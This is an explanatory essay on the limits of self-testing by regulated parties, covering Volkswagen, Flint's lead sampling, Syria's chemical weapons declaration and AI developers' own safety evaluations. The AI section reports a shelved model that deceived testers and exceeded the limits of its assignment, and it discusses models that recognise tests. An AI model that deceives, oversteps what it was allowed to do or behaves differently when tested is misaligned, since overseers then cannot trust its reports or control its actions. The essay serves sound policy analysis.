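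In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including claims over pollution and customs fraud. These sums were separate from a multi-billion-dollar 2016 settlement over the 2.0-litre cars.

Volkswagen could mislead the EPA with accurate laboratory readings because it had not disclosed the software that made emissions during the test so different from emissions in normal driving.

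### How Flint measured lead

In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began using the Flint River to save money. The river water was more corrosive, and the city did not add the chemicals that keep water from corroding pipes. Lead enters drinking water mostly from the pipes and solder between the treatment plant and the tap, so the only way to measure how much people are drinking is to test the water in their homes.

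The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) makes the utility responsible for this testing. The utility must choose homes where lead is likely. In a city with lead service lines (lead pipes that connect buildings to the water main), half of the samples must come from homes with them. After water has stood in the plumbing for at least six hours, someone fills a one-litre bottle with the first water from the tap. The utility may let residents collect the samples, but it cannot then dispute the results by alleging that the residents made a mistake.

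The utility then compares the results with the federal action level, which was 15 parts per billion (ppb) in 2015. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1996), a utility exceeds the action level if more than 10 per cent of samples are above it. Officials usually express this as the 90th percentile. To find it, they order the results from lowest to highest and multiply the number of samples by 0.9 to get the position of the result they need, such as the 90th of 100.

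If the 90th percentile is above 15 ppb, the utility has to warn the public and control corrosion, and it may have to replace lead pipes. Under this rule, a home at 104 ppb counts the same as a home at 16 ppb, and up to a tenth of the samples can be dangerously high without triggering any action.

### Seventy-one samples, then sixty-nine

Flint reported 100 samples for the second half of 2014 but only 71 for the first half of 2015. The state regulator, the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, accepted the smaller number. *Lead Astray*, an investigation by the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan, found that the department lowered the minimum to 60 after the fact, on the grounds that Flint now had fewer than 100,000 residents.

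*A Tale of One City and Two Lead Measurements* (Anderson and Richardson, 2019) lists all 71 results. The highest ten are 11, 13, 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 42, 42 and 104 ppb. Eight of the 71, or more than 10 per cent, are above 15 ppb. The state then told the city to remove the 104 and 20 ppb results, which left six of 69 above 15 ppb.

| | All 71 samples | Without the 104 ppb sample | Without the 104 and 20 ppb samples |
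|---|---|---|---|
| Samples above 15 ppb | 8 (11.3%) | 7 (10.0%) | 6 (8.7%) |
| 90th percentile, federal counting method | 18 ppb | 13 ppb | 11 ppb |
| 90th percentile, interpolated | 18.8 ppb | 15.5 ppb | 12.2 ppb |

Flint's official figure became 11 ppb. Some published accounts give about 19 ppb for all 71 samples and 12 ppb for the remaining 69, because they estimate a value between two neighbouring results. Under either formula, the figure for all 71 samples is above the action level and the figure for the remaining 69 is below it.

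The calculation method does matter if only one sample is removed. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) used interpolation and concluded that Flint would still have been over the action level, at 15.5 ppb. Under the federal method, removing either sample would have been enough to avoid exceeding the action level, because seven of the 70 remaining samples would have been above 15 ppb. That is exactly 10 per cent, and the rule requires more than 10 per cent for an exceedance.

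The result was this fragile partly because the city had no readings between 13 and 18 ppb. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) notes this gap and argues that the city needed more data before anyone could be confident in the conclusion.

### The reasons for leaving them out

The state had a reason for removing each sample. The 104 ppb sample came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, who had been pressing officials about the water and whose house had a filter. The 20 ppb sample came from a business. Federal rules exclude taps with certain filters, give priority to single-family homes, and let a state invalidate a sample from a site that does not qualify. Dan Wyant, the department's director, denied that anyone had dropped the samples to change the result, according to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015).

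The argument about the filter is odd, though, because filters may make readings too low, and this was the highest reading in the survey. Elin Betanzo, a water expert who had worked at the EPA, told Michigan Public that a high result should count even if the site should not have been in the survey. Months earlier, in a February email to state staff, an EPA official had similarly written that other high lead results from the city "still have to be included" in the 90th percentile. Flint Water Study (2015), the website of the Virginia Tech researchers who later tested Flint's water, published the email.

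The state also seems to have looked for ineligible sites only among the high results. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at the EPA, warned about "inliers", faulty measurements that escape notice because they look normal. Some of Flint's low readings may also have come from businesses or from homes with filters. Disqualifying samples only after seeing a high result can bias the overall result, even if each exclusion follows a valid rule.

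Federal rules require a state to record in writing why it invalidated a sample. Marc Edwards, who led the Virginia Tech team, asked for the reasons in September 2015. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality replied in *Request for Disclosure of Official Files* (2015) that its only information was some handwritten notes on a draft report and two pages of laboratory results.

### Earlier choices that lowered the result

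Edwards considered the choice of homes a bigger problem than the two missing samples. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues) later matched the official addresses to a database of pipe materials. Only seven of the 69 homes had lead service lines, about 10 per cent instead of the required 50. The city had also changed most of the homes it tested. Only 13 of the 71 had been among the 100 in the previous round, although under the rules, utilities should return to the same sites where they can.

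The city's instructions to residents and its sample bottles probably lowered the readings too. Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* reports that the city told people to run the cold tap for at least five minutes before letting the water stand. This can flush out water that has been sitting in a lead pipe. The bottles had narrow necks, so residents had to fill them slowly, and a gentle flow dislodges less lead.

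The evidence on flushing is mixed. A Chicago study found higher lead at most sites when taps were not flushed, but the difference was not statistically significant. When New York retested school taps without flushing, about nine times as many exceeded 15 ppb. Federal rules did not specifically ban flushing at the time.

The utility was only partly responsible for this. The city's first report included all 71 samples and showed a result over the action level. The regulator checked the report but made the evidence worse by telling the city to change it. A task force appointed by Michigan's governor placed most of the blame on state agencies and the emergency managers whom the state had put in charge of Flint (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016, *Final Report*).

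### What the outside researchers found

In August 2015, residents and Virginia Tech researchers handed out 300 sampling kits. Residents returned 277, and 268 of these gave valid results from Flint's water system. The team told people to let the water stand for at least six hours and then fill the first bottle at a normal flow. To prevent accusations of tampering, the residents decided to have each householder seal and sign the kit.

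The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb, compared with the official figure of 11 ppb. About 17 per cent of homes were over the action level, and the highest first sample was 158 ppb.

Residents volunteered for the survey, so the sample was not random, and people with discoloured water may have been more willing to take part. The survey also took place in August, when lead levels tend to be higher, whereas the official samples came from the first half of the year. On the other hand, only 12 per cent of the homes had lead service lines, far below the legal requirement. Pieper and colleagues therefore built ten sets of results in which half the homes had lead service lines, and the average 90th percentile lead level rose to 31.7 ppb.

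Lead service lines cannot explain much of the gap between 11 and 26.8 ppb, because they were almost equally rare in both surveys. Differences in flushing, bottles, season, volunteers and other pipe materials may have contributed, but nobody has published an analysis that clearly separates their effects.

The researchers were independent of the state but had a stake in the dispute, and Walters co-wrote the study. But the same team kept sampling after Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015, and reported that lead was falling. By August 2017 the 90th percentile of its samples was 7.9 ppb, and its results no longer conflicted with the official ones. Activists attacked the researchers for reporting the improvement. Separate medical research had also found rising lead levels in the blood of Flint's children, and that finding did not depend on which taps anyone chose to sample.

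### Why regulators still rely on self-testing

Neither case led regulators to take over the testing. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. Manufacturers still run their own tests, and for heavy-duty diesel engines they also supply test results from engines already in use. EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* consists of this data, with confidential business information removed.

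Cost is one likely reason regulators rely on self-testing. West Virginia University's project cost about $69,000 for three cars, and Edwards estimated that the Virginia Tech team spent close to $300,000 on Flint. Regulators would have to pay for similar work on every engine model and in every city if companies and utilities didn't pay for their own tests.

Regulated parties also have access that outside testers often lack. A manufacturer can test a car before anyone buys it, and a utility is supposed to know where its lead pipes are. Virginia Tech had no records of pipe locations when it began sampling in Flint, so it could not target the riskiest homes. Outside checks also tend to come late. Volkswagen had been selling cars with defeat devices for about five years when the West Virginia team published its results, and Flint's residents had been drinking river water for sixteen months before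 Virginia Tech's survey.

The practical compromise is to let the regulated party do most of the testing and to check some of it in ways that party cannot predict. It is hard to know how well this works for cars. ICCT (2020) listed questions that needed more real-world data, including whether any defeat devices were still unidentified.

For water, regulators have mostly tightened the rules on which samples count. In 2018 Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality compiled *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, a file explaining how the state had validated Flint's samples. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements and action level* (2026) lowers the action level to 10 ppb, with compliance due by November 2027. Flint's figure of 11 ppb, calculated after the state removed two samples, would have exceeded that level. Utilities with enough high-risk sites will also have to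 leave lower-risk homes out of the lead calculation, so low results from those homes will no longer bring the figure down. Utilities will still be responsible for the sampling.

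## Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons

The two results that Michigan removed in Flint were on the city's own list, so outsiders could later restore them and redo the calculation. A list is much harder to correct when no outsider knows what is missing. In 2013 Syria's government gave international inspectors an inventory of its chemical weapons, and other countries destroyed the chemicals on it. In 2026, after that government had fallen, inspectors were still finding undeclared bombs and rockets.

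### What a state has to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has implemented the convention since 1997. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements and their lessons for AI. It reports that the OPCW has 193 member states and that its founders modelled it on the IAEA.

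A new member has 30 days to state whether it has chemical weapons. If it does, it must give their exact locations and total quantities, a detailed inventory, and a plan for destroying them. It must also list any plant that has produced chemical weapons since 1946, and any laboratory or test site built mainly for weapons work. An empty bomb designed to carry nerve agent counts as a chemical weapon, and so do the ingredients for the agent, unless the state holds them for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine.

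Inspectors check the inventory against what they find at the declared sites, and later watch the state destroy the weapons. They can also investigate alleged chemical attacks. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state cannot refuse and which may begin within 12 hours of notice. The requesting member has to name a place, so challenge inspections are most useful when someone already knows roughly where to look.

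### What Syria listed

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Convention the following month. The full declaration never became public, but Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025) reports that OPCW documents showed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites. The Associated Press (2026) gives 26 locations, which is also the OPCW's current figure. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a site.

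The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014, and other member states destroyed them all. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

### Why the destruction figures could still be accurate

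Suppose a government has 100 chemical bombs and declares 60. Inspectors count 60 bombs at the declared warehouse, find that the markings match the inventory, and seal the doors. Some weeks later they return, check the seals, and watch workers cut up all 60 bombs. They then report that the government has destroyed 100 per cent of its declared stock.

Every measurement in that report is accurate, but the percentage leaves out the other 40 bombs, stored in a different warehouse, because the inspectors divided by the total the government supplied.

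Something similar happened with Syria's production facilities. The OPCW correctly reported that it had verified the destruction of 27 out of 27. In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the 2013 declaration to add another one, so the list of 27 had been correct as far as it went, but incomplete. (An AI company's list of its data centres could fail in the same way.)

### A decade of unanswered questions

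The OPCW began to doubt the declaration early, and from 2014 its Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's statements with other evidence and asked Syrian officials to explain what did not fit. By May 2026 the OPCW had reported 26 unexplained gaps or contradictions, which it calls outstanding issues, and had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared, or that inspectors could not account for.

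Al-Bab acknowledges that some of the omissions may have been honest mistakes, and Syria later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete. But suspicion of deliberate concealment grew, and in 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, issued a harshly critical report.

Poor record-keeping could not explain the attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after Syria's declared stockpile had left the country. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) gives two obvious possibilities: Syria had not declared all its sarin, or it had started making sarin again. Either would have broken the Convention, but only the first would mean that the original declaration was false.

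In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, to declare everything it still possessed, and to settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

By then the OPCW had good reason to think the declaration was incomplete but did not know what was missing. An attack shows that a weapon existed, but not how many others there are or where they are stored. In October 2024 the United States (2024) told the OPCW's council that the declaration "did not come close to sharing the true extent" of the programme. Two months later President Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

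### What inspectors found after December 2024

The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, let in the inspectors. In March and April 2025 they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including parts of the research centre long thought to have run the weapons programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

In May 2026 the OPCW reported that over 100 locations, besides the 26 Syria had declared, might have been involved in chemical weapons activities. Its teams had not yet visited most of them. They had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples, and found at least four places that Syria might have to declare.

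Inspectors had three main kinds of new evidence:

- **Samples.** In August 2025 they sampled decaying barrels buried in the ground, and the analysis showed a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples from the barrels in January 2026 revealed a second agent.
- **Documents.** Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more in March, the last three containing over 7,500 pages. By June, Syria's UN ambassador put the total at more than 60,000 pages.
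- **Interviews.** The teams held several rounds with experts who had worked on the old programme.

Some problems with custody remained despite the new government's cooperation. Syria reported 75 undeclared gas cylinders in the Aleppo area, but the cylinders then disappeared. The army's investigation into the disappearance was still unfinished in May 2026. Inspectors also had to leave the country in March because of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel.

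Inspectors made their biggest find in May 2026, after returning to Syria. A team visited undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, Syrian Network for Human Rights) counts more than 70 rockets and bombs. It also lists sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that had helped to link government forces to the attacks at Ghouta and Ltamenah.

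Abdulghany writes that the discovery confirmed that the 2013 declaration was deliberate fraud. The OPCW wrote more cautiously that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". This caution is reasonable, because a munition found in 2026 could have been made after 2013. However, rockets of a type used in August 2013 were more likely left off the original list than made later, and the documents found with the weapons may show when Syria acquired them.

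Russia, which had backed Assad, questioned at the UN Security Council in June how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. In September it welcomed Syria's cooperation but accused the OPCW of artificially prolonging the dispute for more than ten years (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) has the transcript). Who made each weapon is a fair question, and the new government has an interest in blaming the old one. But the charge that the OPCW invented the dispute is hard to sustain after its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions.

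### Starting the list again

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add the production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two storage sites for the newly discovered material. The following month the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights.

In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration, then verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were in category three, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. The OPCW had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014. As in the hypothetical warehouse, the match between the stored items and the declaration showed only that the new list was correct.

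In a speech on 24 November, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that a team had also identified what it believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Two days later Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reported that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, so they are accounts from the party being checked, although the speech was public and other news organisations also covered it.

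The OPCW's role has also become less clear. Syria lacks the equipment and money to destroy what it finds, and the OPCW (2025) told its members that its staff would help Syria prepare the inventory and new declarations, which would then need verification. This is practical in a country recovering from civil war, but it means that the inspectors are helping to write the statements they will check. The organisation seems aware of this difficulty, as its director-general reminded members in November 2025 that the Convention separates the declaring state's role from that of OPCW staff.

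Even a cooperative Syrian government may never be able to complete the declaration. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists, and inspectors may be unable to count what the strikes destroyed. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubted there would ever be "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

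### The Soviet biological programme

Syria deceived inspectors, but the OPCW could still publicly identify gaps in its declaration for a decade while Assad was in power. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal process for inspection or verification, and it had no equivalent body to examine Soviet claims. It relies largely on members' commitments and voluntary exchanges of information. The Soviet Union joined and secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification and an excessive reliance on self-reporting. Even in Syria, the OPCW found most of its physical evidence of undeclared munitions after a change of government opened the sites, much as the discovery of the Soviet programme depended on insiders leaving.

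### What a false declaration is good for

Even a false declaration from a government like Assad's can be useful, because it commits the government to specific statements that inspectors can test. At Parchin, for example, the samples counted against Iran's account partly because Iran had said what the building was for.

The same evidence can mean different things depending on what a state has declared. Traces of nerve agent are unremarkable at a declared weapons plant, but at an undeclared site they are evidence of a false declaration or a later violation. A former employee who describes work at an undeclared plant can also contradict the declaration without knowing anything about the rest of the programme. The declaration has to be complete, so one omitted bomb is enough to prove it wrong.

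After the May 2026 discovery, Britain's representative told the Security Council that Assad's government had repeatedly denied having an active programme after 2014, and that the find proved this false, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The OPCW held that Syria's new rulers were still bound by the Convention, and they had to correct the declaration they had inherited.

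This argument has limits because inspectors need some access to evidence before they can contradict a declaration, and for years Assad's government controlled most of the relevant sites, papers and people. A government can also wait until inspectors find something, amend its declaration to include that item, and admit nothing else. The Convention has to allow amendments so that states can fix honest mistakes, and it may be hard to tell these corrections from evasive ones.

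The declaration also did not prevent further attacks. The United States noted that the UN and the OPCW had verified Syria's use of sarin and chlorine after 2013. The declaration was more useful for showing that Syria had broken its commitments, though this depended on how specific it was. If Syria had declared only "some chemical stocks at military sites", a newly discovered warehouse would hardly have contradicted the declaration.

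## Safety tests that AI developers run themselves

The Chemical Weapons Convention specified what Syria had to declare, so inspectors could show that its inventory was false. By contrast, AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to test a model for, run and score the tests, choose how much to publish, and then decide whether the model is fit to release.

### How a company tests its own model

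A developer first chooses what to test for. Large developers usually test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intended, for example whether it lies to them. A company that tests only for chemical and biological risks can report excellent results without having checked whether its model can help with hacking.

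Next, the company has to choose which version of the model to test. Training produces saved copies, called checkpoints, and engineers may keep adjusting the model until shortly before release. Testers might use an early copy without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and a later copy with safeguards to find out what it will do for a customer. Both tests are useful, but readers need to know which copy produced each result.

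The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can give the model a web browser, let it work for ten minutes or ten hours, or train it further on the task. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hacking problem on each independent attempt. If testers allow five attempts and count any success, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

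A low score is convenient for a company testing its own model for a dangerous capability, and the company can get one by not trying very hard to bring the capability out. This can happen without dishonesty, because testers who are short of time also tend to underestimate what a model can do.

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, but for a long answer about laboratory technique, the company needs experts or another AI model to judge whether the advice would work. Someone also has to decide what score is too high. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a new model before staff start using it, but OpenAI itself sets the pass mark.

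Finally, the company writes up the results, usually in a system card. It already knows how every test came out when it decides what to report, just as Michigan officials knew Flint's lead readings when they decided which ones to exclude.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

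When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets or security details if it describes and justifies the redactions, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law does not name a test or set a pass mark. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company with a vague framework may therefore comply more easily than one with a demanding framework.

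SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Including misleading statements is useful because the ban can then cover accurate numbers that give a false impression. But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect an honest company with a weak test.

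New York copied most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, records that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The act also creates a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could eventually ask for more information about tests. The disclosure statement that large developers must file with the office currently covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

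The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company runs lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before putting it on the market. The company also reports the model's risks and safeguards before release to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, as the law firm BCLP explains.

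According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, match what a likely misuser could do, and minimise deception by the model during the test. The institute, an advocacy group, compared what eight developers reported about their elicitation methods. The reported practices included flexible limits on how much text a model could produce during hacking tests, and scores that allowed five attempts.

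| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Standard for tests | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, described in detail | State-of-the-art methods and a full assessment before release |
| Who gets the results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The AI Office, in a report before release |
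| Can officials examine the model? | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power | Yes, they can request access |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### What officials can check

California officials can compare a company's published report with its published framework, and they have a case if the framework promises a hacking test that the report omits. Their job is much harder if the company ran the test badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against making SB 53 the national standard, but the law's text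 supports this claim. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general write rules, but the final version dropped that power.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law has no dedicated regulator, does not specify how developers should test safeguards, and does not require them to keep checking that a model still performs as it did in its original tests.

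*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed account of how California might make SB 53 work, and it is more hopeful about the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. According to the report, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say.

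The trust half is more developed than the verification half. The main tools that SB 53 gives officials for verification are documents, protected whistleblowers and lawsuits. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and that basic choices remain, such as how detailed the frameworks should be. That detail matters for test results because officials can check a company's testing against a framework that specifies which version the company will test, with which tools and for how long.

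California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seems to agree that the state needs more oversight of AI companies. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend options that included mandatory independent verification and auditors working inside the companies, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The recommendations were due on 16 November.

In Europe, officials can look beyond the documents that developers submit. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. But the European Commission's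 *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. The independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

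### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, placing second on the site's public leaderboard behind a Google model. Visitors to LMArena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players.

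Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer, chattier answers full of emojis. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the contests and tightened its rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

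Meta's sentence about the score was accurate, and the company had no hand in the scoring, since the votes came from strangers on a site that Meta did not run. The weak point was the link between the result and the product. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and a reader who missed those words would naturally have assumed that it belonged to the model on offer.

Meta may also have benefited from testing many candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the release. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If the chance variation in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. LMArena disputed the study's conclusions, and Meta may have had other reasons for trying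 so many variants. Still, a reader who sees only one score cannot adjust for the others.

Outsiders could expose the mismatch because Meta had published the model's weights, which let anyone run the published model. LMArena did so within days. Most leading American models, however, are available only through their makers' own services. An outsider who gets a different result from one of them may be unable to tell whether the company changed the model, the settings or the safeguards.

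A leaderboard score is mainly marketing, and SB 53 would not have covered this one, because the law's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks. But a developer could also substitute a different model in a safety test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists ensuring that testers have the correct model as one of the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI. In a test for dangerous capabilities, someone trying to cheat would substitute a weaker model. SB 53 requires a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

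### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly published results that were bad for its business. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking capabilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

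Later that month, OpenAI announced a pause in some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that its rival Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. By OpenAI's account, it stopped certain training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August under new safety requirements.

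OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

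*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly when the company tested its alignment. Compared with its predecessors, it showed more deception and was more likely to exceed the limits of its assignment to get a task done. The combination is especially worrying because a model that oversteps its instructions may also hide it.

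SB 53 would probably not have forced OpenAI to tell the public any of this. Companies must publish test results only once they make a model available to others. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count as a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but the public has no legal right to see the results behind the decision.

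### Why an unfavourable finding is more credible

People tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interests. A company with a model ready to sell has little reason to invent a safety problem and several reasons to overlook one, so its report of a problem is strong evidence that the problem exists.

A developer's reports of problems in its models can be much more reliable than the all-clears it gives based on the same tests. Suppose a company tests 100 models that have a serious flaw and 100 that do not. It announces a problem in 60 of the flawed models. In the other 40, its tests miss the flaw or its managers explain it away. It also mistakenly announces a problem in two of the sound models. Of the 62 models with an announced problem, 60 (about 97 per cent) are flawed. Of the 138 that get the all-clear, 98 (about 71 per cent) are sound.

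When such a company shelves a model, people should think somewhat better of the company, because the decision shows that its tests can produce a failing result and that its managers sometimes act on one. But the announcement provides almost no evidence about the other 40 models, whose flaws the company missed or dismissed. A company could catch a model that lies blatantly and still pass one that deceives more subtly.

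In the same period, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites its own offline tests and a programme of attacks by internal and external testers. The claim may well be true, and the use of outside testers makes it more credible. But the shelving of a different model a few weeks later does not confirm it.

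Bad news can also serve a company's interests. A warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities, so the August statement was less damaging than it looked. Calling a model deceptive is harder to use as advertising. Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models only the week before, which must have limited the damage, and a reputation for caution is valuable to a company seeking the support of investors and regulators. Outsiders therefore cannot work out exactly how much the decision hurt OpenAI, though nothing here suggests that the company invented the problem.

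### Models that recognise a test

Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Tests often have telltale features, such as an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave, and models learn from text that includes discussions of AI testing.

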